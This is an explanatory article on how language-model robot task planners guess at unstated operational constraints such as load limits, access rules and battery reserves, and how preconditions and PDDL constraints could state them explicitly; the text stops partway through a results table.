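# How language-model planners for robots guess at operational constraints, and how explicit metadata could supply them

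## How a language model plans with a robot's skills

A task planner is the part of a robot's software that turns a request into a sequence of actions. Engineers traditionally built planners as fixed programs, such as state machines, and worked out in advance what the robot should do in each situation. Since about 2022, many research groups have instead used a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, because it accepts requests in ordinary sentences. *Human-Robot Interaction in GenAI Architectures via the Agent-Client Protocol* (2026), by Moncada-Ramirez, Ruiz-Sarmiento and Gonzalez-Jimenez, uses the example "Carry the medical box to room 3."

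The language model usually does not control the motors directly. It chooses from a list of skills, which are ready-made abilities with a name and parameters, such as `pick(object)`. For each skill, the model gets a skill description, which is often one sentence long and sometimes missing. Whether a skill will work in a given situation depends on conditions called operational constraints, such as the load the arm can hold, the doors the robot may use, and the charge left in the battery. The model is never told about many of these constraints.

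The word "skill" has a second meaning in current work. In *ETA* (2026), a framework for robot agents, a skill is a page of editable advice to the model, and the callable abilities are called tools. Here, "skill" means a callable ability.

### From a spoken request to the motors

A student team from two Japanese universities regularly enters RoboCup@Home, a yearly competition for household robots. Its robot is a Toyota Human Support Robot, which has a wheeled base and a single arm. *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2026 Team Description Paper* (Fumoto, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the robot processes a spoken command. The speech recogniser Whisper turns the command into text. The software then gives the language model a description of the robot's role, information about the surroundings, the user's command and the available skills. For "Bring me the cup on the desk", the model selects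 `move`, `find_obj` and `grasp`.

A fuller plan for the same type of robot comes from Sim, Da Mota Bruno and Hagiwara (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning*. The command is "Take the cola on the table and pass it to me", and the plan has five calls:

```
Navigation(dining_table)
DetectObject(cola)
Grasp(cola)
Navigation(instruction_point)
Pass()
```

The language model outputs one skill call, the robot carries it out, and the model receives feedback before it outputs the next call. Results from one step can supply the parameters of a later one. In an example from Moncada-Ramirez and colleagues, `detect_objects()` returns the coordinates of a battery, which then go into `navigate_to(X, Y)`. Other systems send the model a new summary at each step. A query in *ADM-Planner* (2026) contains the goal, the list of skills, the robot's position, the object it is holding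 and the outcome of the last skill.

Once the language model calls a skill, conventional robot software takes over. In the navigation system described in *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP* (Lee, Park and Kim, 2026), the language model picks a destination, and an existing navigation program plans the path, steers around obstacles and keeps the robot on course. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a lower level, where controllers compute commands from the chosen action and the sensor readings, and actuators apply them to the robot's body.

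Much of this traffic runs over ROS, the Robot Operating System, a collection of open-source software that a robot's programs use to exchange messages. A skill can be an ordinary function that returns one answer, but for longer jobs, such as driving down a corridor, ROS has a message type called an action. An action has a goal, a stream of feedback and a final result, and the program that sent the goal can cancel it midway. The ROS tutorial *Understanding actions* uses a simulated turtle that turns on the spot. The action's goal is the desired heading in radians, its feedback is the rotation still to go, and its result is the angle turned. The interface specifies a type and a unit for the heading, but it has no field for how fast the turtle may turn or what might be next to it.

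Feedback matters more for a robot than for most software. *HoloAgent-0* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a physical skill can fail partway and that its effects may be irreversible. A robot may drive to the wrong room because its stored map is out of date. In the paper's design, a skill call specifies what the robot should achieve, software specific to that robot determines how, and a status message reports progress, the type of failure and whether recovery is possible. The planner can then retry, ask the user or change the plan.

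In ten trials by Sim and colleagues, the language model planned every task correctly, but the robot completed six. In one of the four failures, the vision software did not detect a bottle of green tea under the room's lighting, so the robot never tried to grasp it. Ten trials in one laboratory are too few to estimate a failure rate, and these failures came from perception and localisation, so better skill descriptions might not have prevented them.

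### From learned estimates to skill lists

SayCan, the best-known early system of this kind, gave the planner information about what the robot could do. Google's robotics group and its sister company Everyday Robots built it in 2022. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), the paper describing the system, begins with the example of a spilled drink. A language model asked for help may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is reasonable advice but useless to a robot that cannot operate one.

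Each SayCan skill had a trained control policy to move the robot, a short label such as "pick up the can", and a learned estimate of the chance that the skill would succeed from where the robot now stood. The system scored every skill with a product:

> p(skill advances the request) ∝ p(skill succeeds, given the current state) × p(label is the right next step, given the request)

The planner multiplies two scores for each skill. The first comes from the robot's own training and estimates how likely the skill is to succeed. The second comes from the language model, which rates how well the skill's label continues the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the request is to fetch a sponge and no sponge is in view. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.1 for success and 0.5 as text, giving 0.05. "Find a sponge" might score 0.9 and 0.4, giving 0.36, so the robot looks for a sponge first. After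 executing the skill with the highest combined score, the robot adds its label to the text and scores every skill again, until "done" scores highest.

The success estimate improved the plans. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, and the robot carried out 74% of the instructions. When Ahn and colleagues removed the estimate, correct plans fell to 67%. The largest drop, from 64% to 18%, was on eleven instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings, such as whether it had already picked up the can.

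This knowledge was narrow because, in training, an attempt earned a reward of 1 if the robot completed the command and 0 if it did not. A number learned from those rewards would not reflect a rule against carrying drinks into a meeting room, and no one could work out a weight limit from it.

Later designs moved the robot's abilities into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. A survey by Song, Bai and colleagues (2025), *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models*, traces the change. Inner Monologue added feedback during execution, which SayCan had only in the form of its success estimates. Code as Policies put the robot's programming interface into the prompt and had the model write a short program against it. Adding a skill this way is much less work, because the builder writes a few lines of text and doesn't have to train a success estimate, as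 SayCan required. But the text doesn't include a measured chance of success unless somebody adds one. The public demonstration version of SayCan also had no success estimate for its tabletop robot, so it used an object detector instead.

In late 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that language models now use to discover and call external tools. A server program on the robot's side publishes a list of tools, and the application using the language model fetches the list and sends back calls. MCP requires each tool to have a name and a schema, which formally lists the tool's parameters and their types. A plain-language description is optional. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a study of MCP security, explains that the names and descriptions then go into the model's context. When a call fails, the server can return an error message that the model may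 use to correct itself.

Making a robot function into an MCP tool takes little work. Lee and colleagues mark a Python function with one extra line and declare its schema. In *VIA* (2026), a robot-control system, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex get each tool's signature and its docstring, the explanatory comment at the top of a function. Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025), in *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills*, did the same for a mobile robot that moves workpieces between factory stations, and relied on code comments for the explanation. Ready-made servers reduce the work further. According to the announcement *ROS MCP Server Release!*, users can control existing ROS robots in natural language with "no changes to the robot's code required", and *Nav2 MCP Server* offers route planning and docking through the same protocol. This is convenient, but it also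 means that people can connect a language-model planner to a robot without going back to write down the assumptions in its code.

A language model can also control a robot without a list of skills. *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) ran four AI agents on 100 manipulation tasks, and the strongest, GPT-6-Astra, solved 92% with its native controls and 61% when restricted to packaged skills. So a strong model may do better without packaged skills, at least on tasks like those. Packaged skills could still save time and computation, and a robot that is already installed tends to come with its functions in place.

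### How little a description contains

The RoboCup robot has twelve predefined skills, and Fumoto and colleagues name four of them: `find_obj`, `grasp`, `move` and `observe_obj`. They describe `find_obj` as object detection and `grasp` as estimating a grasp point from a 3D point cloud, but they don't describe the other two. A hardware appendix, written for people, adds that the arm has five degrees of freedom and a lift that adjusts its height between roughly 0.75 and 1.35 metres, but it gives no maximum load. A short competition paper doesn't need to include one, but a planner given only that description of `grasp` would have no basis for treating a full saucepan differently from a paper cup.

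The prompt that Sim and colleagues print in condensed form is less detailed. It lists `Grasp(arg)` and the other functions without describing them. The line headed "Constraints" covers only the form of the answer: one function per output, no bare room names, and only locations from the list.

*Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (Shi, Huai et al., 2026) gives both the descriptions of its robots' skills and details of the skills themselves, which is rare and useful. Its table describes `pick_and_place`, a skill for the UR5e robot arm, as "Move a supported visible object in the UR5e workspace". The word "supported" matters because the skill is a learned policy, trained on demonstrations that covered a particular set of objects and places. The planner's prompt, as printed in the paper, omits this description and shows only `pick_and_place(item_name,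 source, target)`. For the wheeled robot, `navigate_to` has a parameter called `with_item` that is always set to "none", perhaps because that robot cannot carry anything, but the table does not give the reason.

Some prompts do better. One in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) states that the robot can pick up an object only when it is near it. This is a precondition, a condition that must be true before the skill may start. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), a model writes up its own successful programs as new skills. The description should be "one short sentence", but preconditions and effects have separate fields. These examples come from a handful of research systems, and commercial installers may write longer or shorter descriptions.

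The missing facts usually exist somewhere. Some are in configuration files. In *ASPIRE* (2026), which connects an AI agent to a two-armed robot over MCP, joint limits and camera calibration come from a "station profile" in the robot's own software. Other facts are in the manufacturer's manual. The integrator, the person who set the robot up on site, probably remembers a fair number more, such as that the east lift is too narrow for it.

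### An invented example: the sample cooler

Consider a hospital delivery robot, invented for illustration, with a wheeled base, an arm and three skills. Its planner receives this list:

| Skill | Description |
|---|---|
| `navigate_to(location)` | Drives the robot to a named location. |
| `pick(object)` | Picks up an object with the gripper. |
| `place(object, location)` | Puts the held object down at a location. |

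A technician tells it: "Take the sample cooler from the laboratory to Ward 3." A language model would very likely produce something close to this, also invented:

```
navigate_to(laboratory)
pick(sample_cooler)
navigate_to(ward_3)
place(sample_cooler, ward_3)
```

Every call in the plan is on the list, the parameters are filled in, and the order is right. A technician who read the plan on a screen would probably approve it.

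The delivery will work only if the arm can lift the full cooler and the gripper fits its handle. The robot must also be allowed to drive with a load held out in front of it, and the cooler must stay upright on the way. The battery needs enough charge for the trip and the return to the charger. The route may include a lift or a door that needs a badge, and the robot may not be allowed on Ward 3, or not at this hour. The samples may have a limit on their time out of the refrigerator, counted from the laboratory door or from some earlier point. The place where the cooler should go on the ward may be out of the arm's reach, and somebody may have to sign for the delivery. If `pick` fails, the robot may report the failure, or it may drive off with an empty gripper.

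The three descriptions settle none of this, and the four-line plan would look the same whatever the answers were.

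## Physical, permission and resource constraints

The questions that the sample-cooler plan left open are all about operational constraints. An operational constraint is a condition that must hold before a particular robot should use a skill at a particular site and time. Physical constraints determine whether the robot is able to use the skill, permission constraints determine whether it is allowed to, and resource constraints determine whether enough resources are available, given what the rest of the job will need and what other robots and people are using.

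A robot that ignores a physical constraint usually drops something or gets stuck, and somebody notices. A robot that ignores a permission constraint may deliver a cooler successfully, but to a ward it was not allowed to enter. A robot that uses too much of a resource, such as battery charge, often causes no harm at the time but runs out during a later errand.

### Load, access and charge

A robot arm's maximum load is rarely a single number. The data sheet for the Gen3 arm from Kinova (2026) gives a payload of 2.0 kg over the arm's full range and 4.0 kg in mid-range, with a footnote that adds "without gripper". Suppose the full cooler weighs 1.8 kg and the gripper 0.9 kg (both invented). The arm then carries 2.7 kg, which is within its rating in mid-range but over it at full stretch. In Boston Dynamics' *Arm and gripper specifications* for the four-legged robot Spot, the limit also depends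 on duration and temperature. The arm can lift up to 11 kg, but only 5 kg continuously at half a metre's extension. Both figures are for 22 °C, although the arm can operate from −20 to 45 °C.

The limit also depends on the robot, even when several robots share a skill. *SMART-LLM* (Kannan, Venkatesh and Min, 2023) describes a system that plans for teams of robots, and gives the example of a maximum mass for the skill `PickUpObject`. If an object is too heavy for one robot, the planner can assign more robots to it. Other physical constraints are not numerical. For example, a robot cannot pick up a cooler if its gripper still holds a clipboard from its previous step.

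Permission constraints cover who may order what, where and when. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), a framework for limiting what software agents do, gives the example of an agent engaged to analyse data, which may not use a payment service "even if technically accessible". In buildings, physical and permission constraints can overlap. A badge-operated door physically stops a robot without a badge, but it is there to enforce a permission, which still applies when somebody props the door open. The identity of the person asking is even harder to establish. Ubiquity Robotics' *Introduction to Open-RMF*, a guide to open-source software that coordinates fleets of robots from different makers, describes a web dashboard where users log in and perform the actions they have authority for, but a request spoken to a robot in a corridor comes without a login.

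Resources include energy, time and the exclusive use of something, such as an arm or a lift. In Open-RMF, an integrator can mark a cluster of lanes on the map as a "mutex group", which only one robot may occupy at a time. Other robots must wait until the group unlocks, even if the traffic software would have let them through, according to ROSCon's *The State of Open RMF*. Robots that share resources also need an order of priority. In the robot framework of Changi General Hospital in Singapore, an urgent pharmacy delivery overrides a delivery of drinks. A robot delivering drinks may therefore have to wait for a lift that it is able and permitted to use.

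Battery thresholds are hard to classify. *Insufficient battery capacity* (cwrx777, 2022), a question on an Open-RMF forum, includes a configuration file with a recharge threshold of 0.20, the "battery level below which robots in this fleet will not operate". A robot at 19% can still drive, but the threshold protects energy it will need later, so it counts as a resource constraint here. However, somebody chose the number, and a supervisor could lower it in an emergency. Rated loads are also partly chosen, since manufacturers normally leave a margin, but the arm's strength still limits what it can lift if a supervisor waives the rated load.

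### Goals, preferences and general norms

The user's goal is what should be true at the end, in this case that the cooler is on Ward 3. Constraints limit how the robot may achieve it. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) train language-model planners on formally written constraints and define reaching the goal separately from safety. A plan reaches the goal if its last state satisfies the goal, and it is safe if it respects every constraint. The four-line hospital plan could get the cooler to Ward 3 but break a constraint, or respect every constraint but fail to get the cooler there.

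A preference is something the user would like but will give up. In *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, Gerevini and Long (2005) describe a planning notation that lets the user attach a weight to each preference. A plan that violates a preference remains valid but scores worse. In one of their examples, three plans complete the same three jobs. The best-scoring plan takes 4 hours and skips both a coffee break and a paper review, and the worst takes 8 hours and includes both. This kind of trade-off is sensible for a coffee break but would be a mistake for a load limit, because a plan that overloaded the arm could still score better if it saved enough time.

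General norms against harm, such as not injuring people, apply to every robot in every building, and a language model can learn them from ordinary text. It cannot learn from such text about an operational constraint like the east lift in one hospital being too narrow for a particular robot. Some safety constraints are also operational constraints. Fan and colleagues count "the ferry must never be overloaded" as a safety constraint, but somebody still has to supply the ferry's maximum load.

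Operational constraints also differ from advice on how to find a good plan. Drew McDermott, who released the first version of the planning language PDDL in 1998, had the maxim "physics, not advice". Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, take it to mean that a planning language should describe how the world works and leave the search to the planner. By that distinction, "prefer short routes" is advice, while "the corridor closes at 22:00" is a fact about the world, though not really a physical one.

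### What changes, and who knows it

Some of these facts stay the same for the whole job, while others change from step to step. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) calls a fact or number static if no action in the model affects it. The arm's rated load is static, for example, but the contents of the gripper are not. This definition covers only changes made by the planner's own actions. If a cleaner can lock a door but the model has no locking action, the model treats the door's state as static, and the planner may send the robot to a locked door.

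The facts also have different owners. For the invented hospital robot, they might divide like this:

| Fact | Kind | During the job | Who can vouch for it | Where it can stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated load of the bare arm | physical | fixed | manufacturer | data sheet |
| Mass of the fitted gripper | physical | fixed | integrator | robot's configuration |
| Object now in the gripper | physical | changing | sensors | live reading only |
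| Staff who may send samples | permission | normally fixed | site | site rules |
| Ward 3 closes to robots at 22:00 | permission | fixed rule, moving clock | site | site rules, plus a clock |
| Charge to keep in reserve | resource | fixed | integrator | robot's configuration |
| Charge now in the battery | resource | changing | sensors | live reading only |
| Whether the lift is free | resource | changing | lift controller | live reading only |

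Most constraints compare a limit with a reading, and the two often come from different places. For the rule "keep at least 20% charge", the integrator sets the 20% limit and a sensor measures the current charge. The integrator can write the limit into a file months in advance. Including the reading in the same file would be worse than omitting it, because it would be wrong within minutes but still look authoritative.

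No single party can vouch for the whole constraint, either. Kinova can vouch for the bare arm's 2.0 kg capacity, but only the person who attached the gripper knows how much of that is left for the cooler. Lifts also need local work that a robot manufacturer can't do in the factory. OSRF's *Lifts (i.e. Elevators)*, a guide to connecting lifts to Open-RMF, tells integrators to draw each lift on the site's map with its correct name and levels.

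Written limits can also be wrong or ambiguous. The file that cwrx777 posted gives the battery a capacity of 400 ampere-hours at 24 volts, or 9.6 kilowatt-hours. That is a lot for a 70 kg robot, and a full charge at the stated current would take about 45 hours. The 400 may be a test value or a typo for 40, but the line gives only a unit and no source, so a reader can't tell. Another setting, `recharge_soc`, has two incompatible definitions. According to a comment in the file, it is the level to charge up to. According to ROS's programming reference, *Class EasyFullControl::FleetConfiguration*, it is the level below which the robot's next task will be to recharge. The file sets it to 1.0, so under the second definition the robot would return to the charger after every errand.

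### Preconditions and effects

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, gives conditions like these an exact form. It describes each action by its preconditions and its effects, which are the changes the action makes. In the system of Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, an engineer writes both for every skill, beside the plain-language descriptions that the language model reads. For the invented robot's `pick`, the engineer might write:

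```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?o - item ?l - location)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?l) (item-at ?o ?l)
                     (gripper-empty)
                     (<= (mass ?o) (load-limit)))
  :effect (and (holding ?o)
               (not (gripper-empty))
               (not (item-at ?o ?l))))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders for a particular object and place. The precondition requires the robot and the object to be in the same place, the gripper to be empty, and the object's mass to be within the limit. Because `pick` makes `gripper-empty` false, a second `pick` cannot follow until another action, such as `place`, makes it true again.

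Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2024), in *Dealing with Numeric and Metric Time Constraints in PDDL3*, set out the standard definitions. A state gives a value to every fact and number in the model. An action is applicable in a state if the state satisfies its preconditions. A plan a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ is executable if there are states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, beginning with the actual starting state, such that for every i from 0 to n − 1:

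> sᵢ satisfies the preconditions of aᵢ, and sᵢ₊₁ is the result of applying aᵢ in sᵢ

A plan is executable if each action is applicable in the state left by the one before, and valid if the last state also satisfies the goal. Both depend on the engineer's model. If the engineer leaves out the mass limit, a plan to lift a filing cabinet counts as executable even if the cabinet is too heavy for the robot.

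Some conditions must hold throughout an action, such as a drive down a corridor. The version of the language that Fox and Long describe, made for a 2002 planning competition, can require a condition at the start of an action, at the end, or "over all" of the time between. For example, a truck must stay put while a crane loads it. For the hospital robot, "the cooler is upright" would have to hold over all of the drive, because checking it only at the laboratory and on the ward would miss a spill in between.

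### When every step passes and the total fails

A cumulative constraint limits what the steps use between them. For energy, with starting charge E, step costs e₁ to eₙ and a reserve R:

> E − (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) ≥ R

Suppose a hypothetical robot has 60% charge, must keep 20% in reserve, and has three deliveries to make, each using 14% of the battery's capacity. Its software rejects any delivery that would use more than 15% or start with less than 20% charge. The deliveries start at 60%, 46% and 32%, so all three pass both checks, but the robot finishes at 18%, below its reserve.

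The rules fail because they check the charge a step uses and the charge remaining separately. A sound precondition has to subtract the first from the second before the step runs. Bonassi and colleagues do this with regression, which takes a condition that must hold after an action and derives the condition that must hold before it. If x must always stay above 10 and an action reduces x by 2, the action needs the precondition x > 12. Here the third delivery would need 20 + 14 = 34%, and the robot has 32%, so the program would reject the delivery.

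The effects must also keep the level up to date. In one of Fox and Long's examples, a car starts in Paris with 100 units of fuel. Driving from Paris to Berlin takes 40 units, Berlin to Rome 30, and Rome to Madrid 50. Each leg is well within a full tank, but the car reaches Rome with only 30 units and can't go on to Madrid. The model rules out that last leg because every drive subtracts the fuel it uses. Without that effect, the trip to Madrid would be executable in the model.

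A robot can refuse a task correctly but too late, when the job is already under way. An Open-RMF user in *Automatic charging behaviour* had split the moving of a cart into four tasks and sent them one at a time. The user asked whether the robot would go to the charger with the cart still on top if the battery fell below its threshold during the second task. A developer replied, "I strongly strongly recommend not breaking apart tasks like this," because Open-RMF assumes that each task is self-contained. A language model that issues one skill call at a time splits a job in much the same way, so the resource needs of the whole job have to be added up before the first call.

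Frequent battery checks don't necessarily help either. In *Apply the Safety Factor for Retreating to Charger During Continuous Tasks*, alex-roba reports that Open-RMF runs one of its battery checks, which uses a safety factor of 1.2, only when a robot is idle. Alex-roba's robot got a new small task as soon as it finished the last one, so it was never idle and the check never ran.

If the plan includes a stop at the charger, the formula counts that step's energy use as negative, so the robot could fall below its reserve on the way and still finish well above it. The condition then has to hold after every step. The reserve may also depend on where the robot ends up. A developer explains to RDaneelOlivav (2022), in *How doe sthe automatic go to battery task work?*, that Open-RMF uses a timer to regularly estimate how much energy an idle robot would need to return to its charger from its current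 position. The energy figures in the formula are also estimates. The battery library in ROS Index's *Repository Summary* calculates them from the energy a robot spends speeding up and slowing down along its path, so a worn battery or a heavy cooler could make them too low.

If a robot does two things at once, its plan may allocate the same battery charge to both. Fox and Long avoid this by subtracting all the energy an action will use when the action starts, and adding the energy from a recharge only when the recharge ends. No two actions can then use the same unit of energy, but some plans that would have worked will be rejected.

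Ye and Tan apply the same arithmetic to software agents, with a separate budget for each resource and a rule that delegated budgets may not exceed the parent's. They describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000, though each message presumably cost little.

### Conditions on the whole sequence

Some rules concern the order or timing of events, and no sum captures them. Gerevini and Long designed PDDL3 for these in 2005. Its constraints apply to the entire series of states that a plan passes through, and an engineer can put them in the description of the domain, where they bind every plan. Gerevini and Long had in mind conditions that "are not physical limitations", such as legal rules and operating procedures. PDDL3 suits a hospital's site rules for that reason. Two invented ones would look like this:

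```
(:constraints (and
  (always (>= (charge) 20))
  (sometime-before (robot-at ward_3)
                   (robot-at disinfection_point))))
```

`always` requires a condition to hold in every state. `sometime-before` can require that if the robot is ever on Ward 3, it was at the disinfection point in some earlier state. Other operators require a condition to hold at least once, at most once, or within a deadline. A plan is valid if it is executable, reaches the goal and satisfies all the constraints.

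The exact meaning of an operator matters. A robot that disinfects itself, drives through an isolation room and then enters Ward 3 satisfies the rule above, but the infection-control team surely didn't want that. Deadlines can also be measured in different units. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) includes an example of goods that spoil on long journeys and should reach a depot within 2,390 time units of loading, much like blood samples out of the refrigerator. In Bonassi and colleagues' version of the same operator, the number counts states, so a limit of 30 would mean 30 steps, however many minutes they took.

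PDDL3 does not allow these operators inside preconditions, which apply only to the present state or, for "over all", to the duration of one action. A program can instead turn a rule about the whole sequence into ordinary preconditions by adding facts to the state that record what has happened so far. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. For the disinfection rule, visiting the disinfection point would set a fact such as `seen-disinfection`, and every action that ends on Ward 3 would have that fact as a precondition.

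Checking each step before the robot takes it works for rules whose violation can't be undone. If the robot enters the ward undisinfected, no later step can repair that, so the program has to refuse the step that would take it there. No single step breaks a rule like "Return the empty cooler at some point", because the robot can always put off the return. A program can find that omission only by checking whether the cooler has been returned by the end of the plan.

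## Why planners guess at constraints they were not told

The rules for Ward 3 constrain a plan only because an engineer wrote them down. The language model that planned the cooler delivery had three one-line descriptions to work from. It planned the whole trip anyway, as if the arm were strong enough, the ward open and the battery full. A plausible explanation has four steps:

1. A description of what a skill does leaves open when the robot may use it.
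2. The planner has to output a next step, and it seldom asks, looks or declines instead.
3. It therefore fills the gap with what is usual in its training data.
4. What is usual often differs from this robot and this site.

If this argument is right, a planner can follow every instruction it was given and still send the robot into a closed ward. Each step of the argument needs its own evidence, since a planner that asked good questions, or worked only with typical robots in typical buildings, would seldom make a mistake because of a missing constraint.

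### What a description leaves open

The invented robot's planner receives "Picks up an object with the gripper" as its description of `pick`. That description fits an arm that can lift half a kilogram as well as one that can lift twenty kilograms. A better language model may detect that the load limit is missing, but it cannot infer the limit from the description.

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, define this kind of gap formally. A problem in their scheme has variables, constraints that link them, some known values and a target to work out. It is underspecified if the constraints and the known values together do not determine the target. For the cooler, the target is whether the arm can lift it:

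> liftable ⇔ mass of cooler + mass of gripper ≤ rated load

If the planner has the two masses, 1.8 kg and 0.9 kg in the earlier example, only the rated load is missing, and one question can supply it. If the cooler's mass is missing too, the planner needs two answers. A planner may also lack the constraint itself. It probably has the general information that arms have load limits, but nothing would prompt it to check for a local rule that robots must visit a disinfection point before Ward 3.

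Software tools have these gaps too, but they matter less. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which describes a robot system called Thea, points out that before the first call, the model knows only a tool's name, description and input schema. A coding tool's description rarely needs to cover when the tool will fail. A physical tool often runs a learned policy that succeeds only some of the time, so Thea's tool descriptions include preconditions. If a call fails, the model also gets a reason, such as "the robot is too far from the target to grasp", which helps with the next attempt if the first one did no damage.

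*Towards Agentic Robots*, an October 2026 survey by Qin, Wu and colleagues, likewise argues that robot interfaces in general should give more than the names and inputs of skills. An agent should also know when it can use a skill, what conditions the skill requires and how to tell that the skill has finished. Written conditions do not guarantee good choices, though. The survey cites EmbodiedTool, a system with more than a hundred tools, each with a card listing its inputs, outputs and trigger conditions. Agents using the cards almost always produced calls in the correct form, but they picked the right tool far less often.

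A gap in the description causes problems only when no other part of the system has the missing fact. In *ADM-Planner*, a conventional program checks the robot's carrying capacity before any step runs, so leaving that limit out of the description is harmless.

### Whether planners notice the gap

Many planners have few ways to express doubt. The prompt that Sim and colleagues wrote for their household robot requires one function call per output, and the invented hospital robot has no skill for asking a technician a question, so a model planning for either robot can object only by breaking the output format.

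*QuestBench* tests what models do when they can ask for missing facts. Its planning part has 7,500 block-stacking puzzles, each with a goal and an incomplete account of where the blocks are. In some puzzles, one more fact would determine the shortest plan, while in others the shortest plan is the same whatever the missing facts are. The model chooses from a list that averages 46 entries and includes facts it could ask about and an option saying that no question is needed.

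With no worked examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose correctly in 47% of the puzzles, o1-preview in 42% and GPT-4o in 24%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8%, or 34% when prompted to reason step by step. A simple search program looking ten levels deep scored 94%, so the puzzles are reasonable. On school maths problems with one number removed, the same four models scored between 85% and 91%.

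To check whether the models were just poor at stacking blocks, Li and colleagues kept only the puzzles that a model could solve when given the missing fact. Gemini's score rose to 54%, so it often failed to find what was missing even in puzzles it could otherwise solve.

In a further test, the models could either solve a problem or answer "not sure". About 42% of the planning problems lacked a necessary fact. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 answered "not sure" in 4.6% of cases, Gemini in 1.4% and GPT-4o in 0.7%. Li and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models overconfident, as earlier research had found. They ran these experiments between June 2024 and March 2025, and newer models have replaced all the ones they tested, so the percentages are weak evidence about a planner installed today. The pattern may be more durable, because a study that hid parts of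 a PDDL model from planners, described in the next section, also found that they rarely sensed or abstained.

More recent models can avoid guessing if the prompt tells them to. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests three models on 100 problems in a simulated building with nine rooms. The model knows which room it is in and which room contains a coin, but not how the rooms connect. One prompt tells it to use only facts it has received or observed, and to plan as far as those facts allow. Another tells it to infer whatever is missing and plan all the way to the coin. The simulator rejects impossible moves, and the model then plans again from where it is.

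Some of the guessing runs also came with accurate statistics about the layouts, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of them. The table gives averages per problem when the models wrote the plans themselves:

| Model | Observed facts only | Guessing | Guessing with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.03 failures, 4.23 calls | 3.10 failures, 4.09 calls | 1.47 failures, 2.47 calls |
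| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.09 failures, 4.43 calls | 2.69 failures, 3.68 calls | 1.51 failures, 2.51 calls |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 failures, 4.45 calls | 2.61 failures, 3.61 calls | 1.62 failures, 2.62 calls |

A failure is an attempt that did not reach the coin, usually because the simulator rejected a move. A call is one request to the language model. Every combination eventually solved at least 99% of the problems. The cautious prompt nearly eliminated failures but required up to two extra calls.

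Huang and colleagues also tried a prompt that let the model decide whether to guess. This is closer to an ordinary robot prompt, which usually doesn't mention guessing. Without statistics, the models were more careful than when told to guess, with 1.1 to 2.2 failures per problem. When given statistics, they guessed from them and failed 1.3 to 1.5 times per problem, almost as often as when told to guess.

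So these models can gather information before they act, and their failure to do so is largely a default that a prompt can change. But caution is especially useful in the coin problems because entering a room reveals its exits, whereas the hospital robot would learn nothing about its load limit by driving to the laboratory.

### Where the guesses come from

None of these experiments traces a guess about a robot's load or battery to particular training text. The evidence that such guesses come from training data is indirect, and rests on comparing how much guessing helps in different settings. In the coin building, where the layout is arbitrary, guessing without statistics saved only 3% to 19% of the calls. Huang and colleagues also built a simulated household with five rooms and ordinary contents, where the model has to find an object and move it somewhere else. They supplied no statistics,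 so the model had only its own knowledge of where people keep things, and guessing saved 33% of the calls for DeepSeek-Flash and 38% for Qwen3.8-27B. They infer that the models drew on common sense from their training. The two settings differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A model can also record a guess as a fact. In another version of the coin experiment, the model wrote a PDDL file describing the building, and a conventional planning program worked out the route. The models listed many of the likelier connections in the file as facts, partly because an ordinary PDDL file either lists a fact as true or leaves it out, and can't express "86% of the time". But the notation doesn't fully explain the errors. When given the statistics, Gemini-3-Flash contradicted facts it already had at a rate of 0.79 times per problem, up from 0.47 without the statistics. In some of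 these cases, it put a likely connection back in the file after observing that the connection was absent.

A person can at least open the file and find the assumptions, such as a line that connects two rooms nobody has checked. When the model writes the plan directly, its assumptions are not written down. `pick(sample_cooler)` makes sense only if the arm can lift the cooler, but the plan contains no claim about weight for a technician to question. The assumed value may also vary. In robot trials at the German research centre DFKI, planners chose varying recharge targets.

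### When the usual value is wrong

A person can normally reach a cup they see on the table in front of them, but this is much less reliable for a robot arm with a camera. Ying, Du and colleagues (2025) show the consequences in *RoboInspector*, where eight language models wrote control code for simulated arms doing jobs such as putting rubbish in a bin or opening a wine bottle. They ran each of 216 combinations of task, instruction and model 50 times.

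Some of the randomly placed objects were far from the robot. The camera covered a larger area than the arm could reach, and no program checked the camera's coordinates before they reached the language models. The models therefore planned movements to objects beyond the arm's range, and the arm stopped at the edge of its workspace without finishing the action.

Ying and colleagues call this behaviour "infeasible", one of four types of failure they identified. It made up the largest share of failures when the instruction gave an object, an action and a purpose, as in "drop the rubbish into the bin". A more detailed instruction added constraints, such as the dimensions of the space in which the arm could work, and prompted the model to explain when it could not do the job. In one of the two software frameworks they tested, average success rose on all five of the more complex tasks:

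| Task | Object, action and purpose | With constraints added |
|---|---|---|
| Slide a block to a target | 71% | 78% |
| Change a clock | 65% | 72% |
| Take out a light bulb | 62% | 70% |
| Put rubbish in a bin | 59% | 69% |
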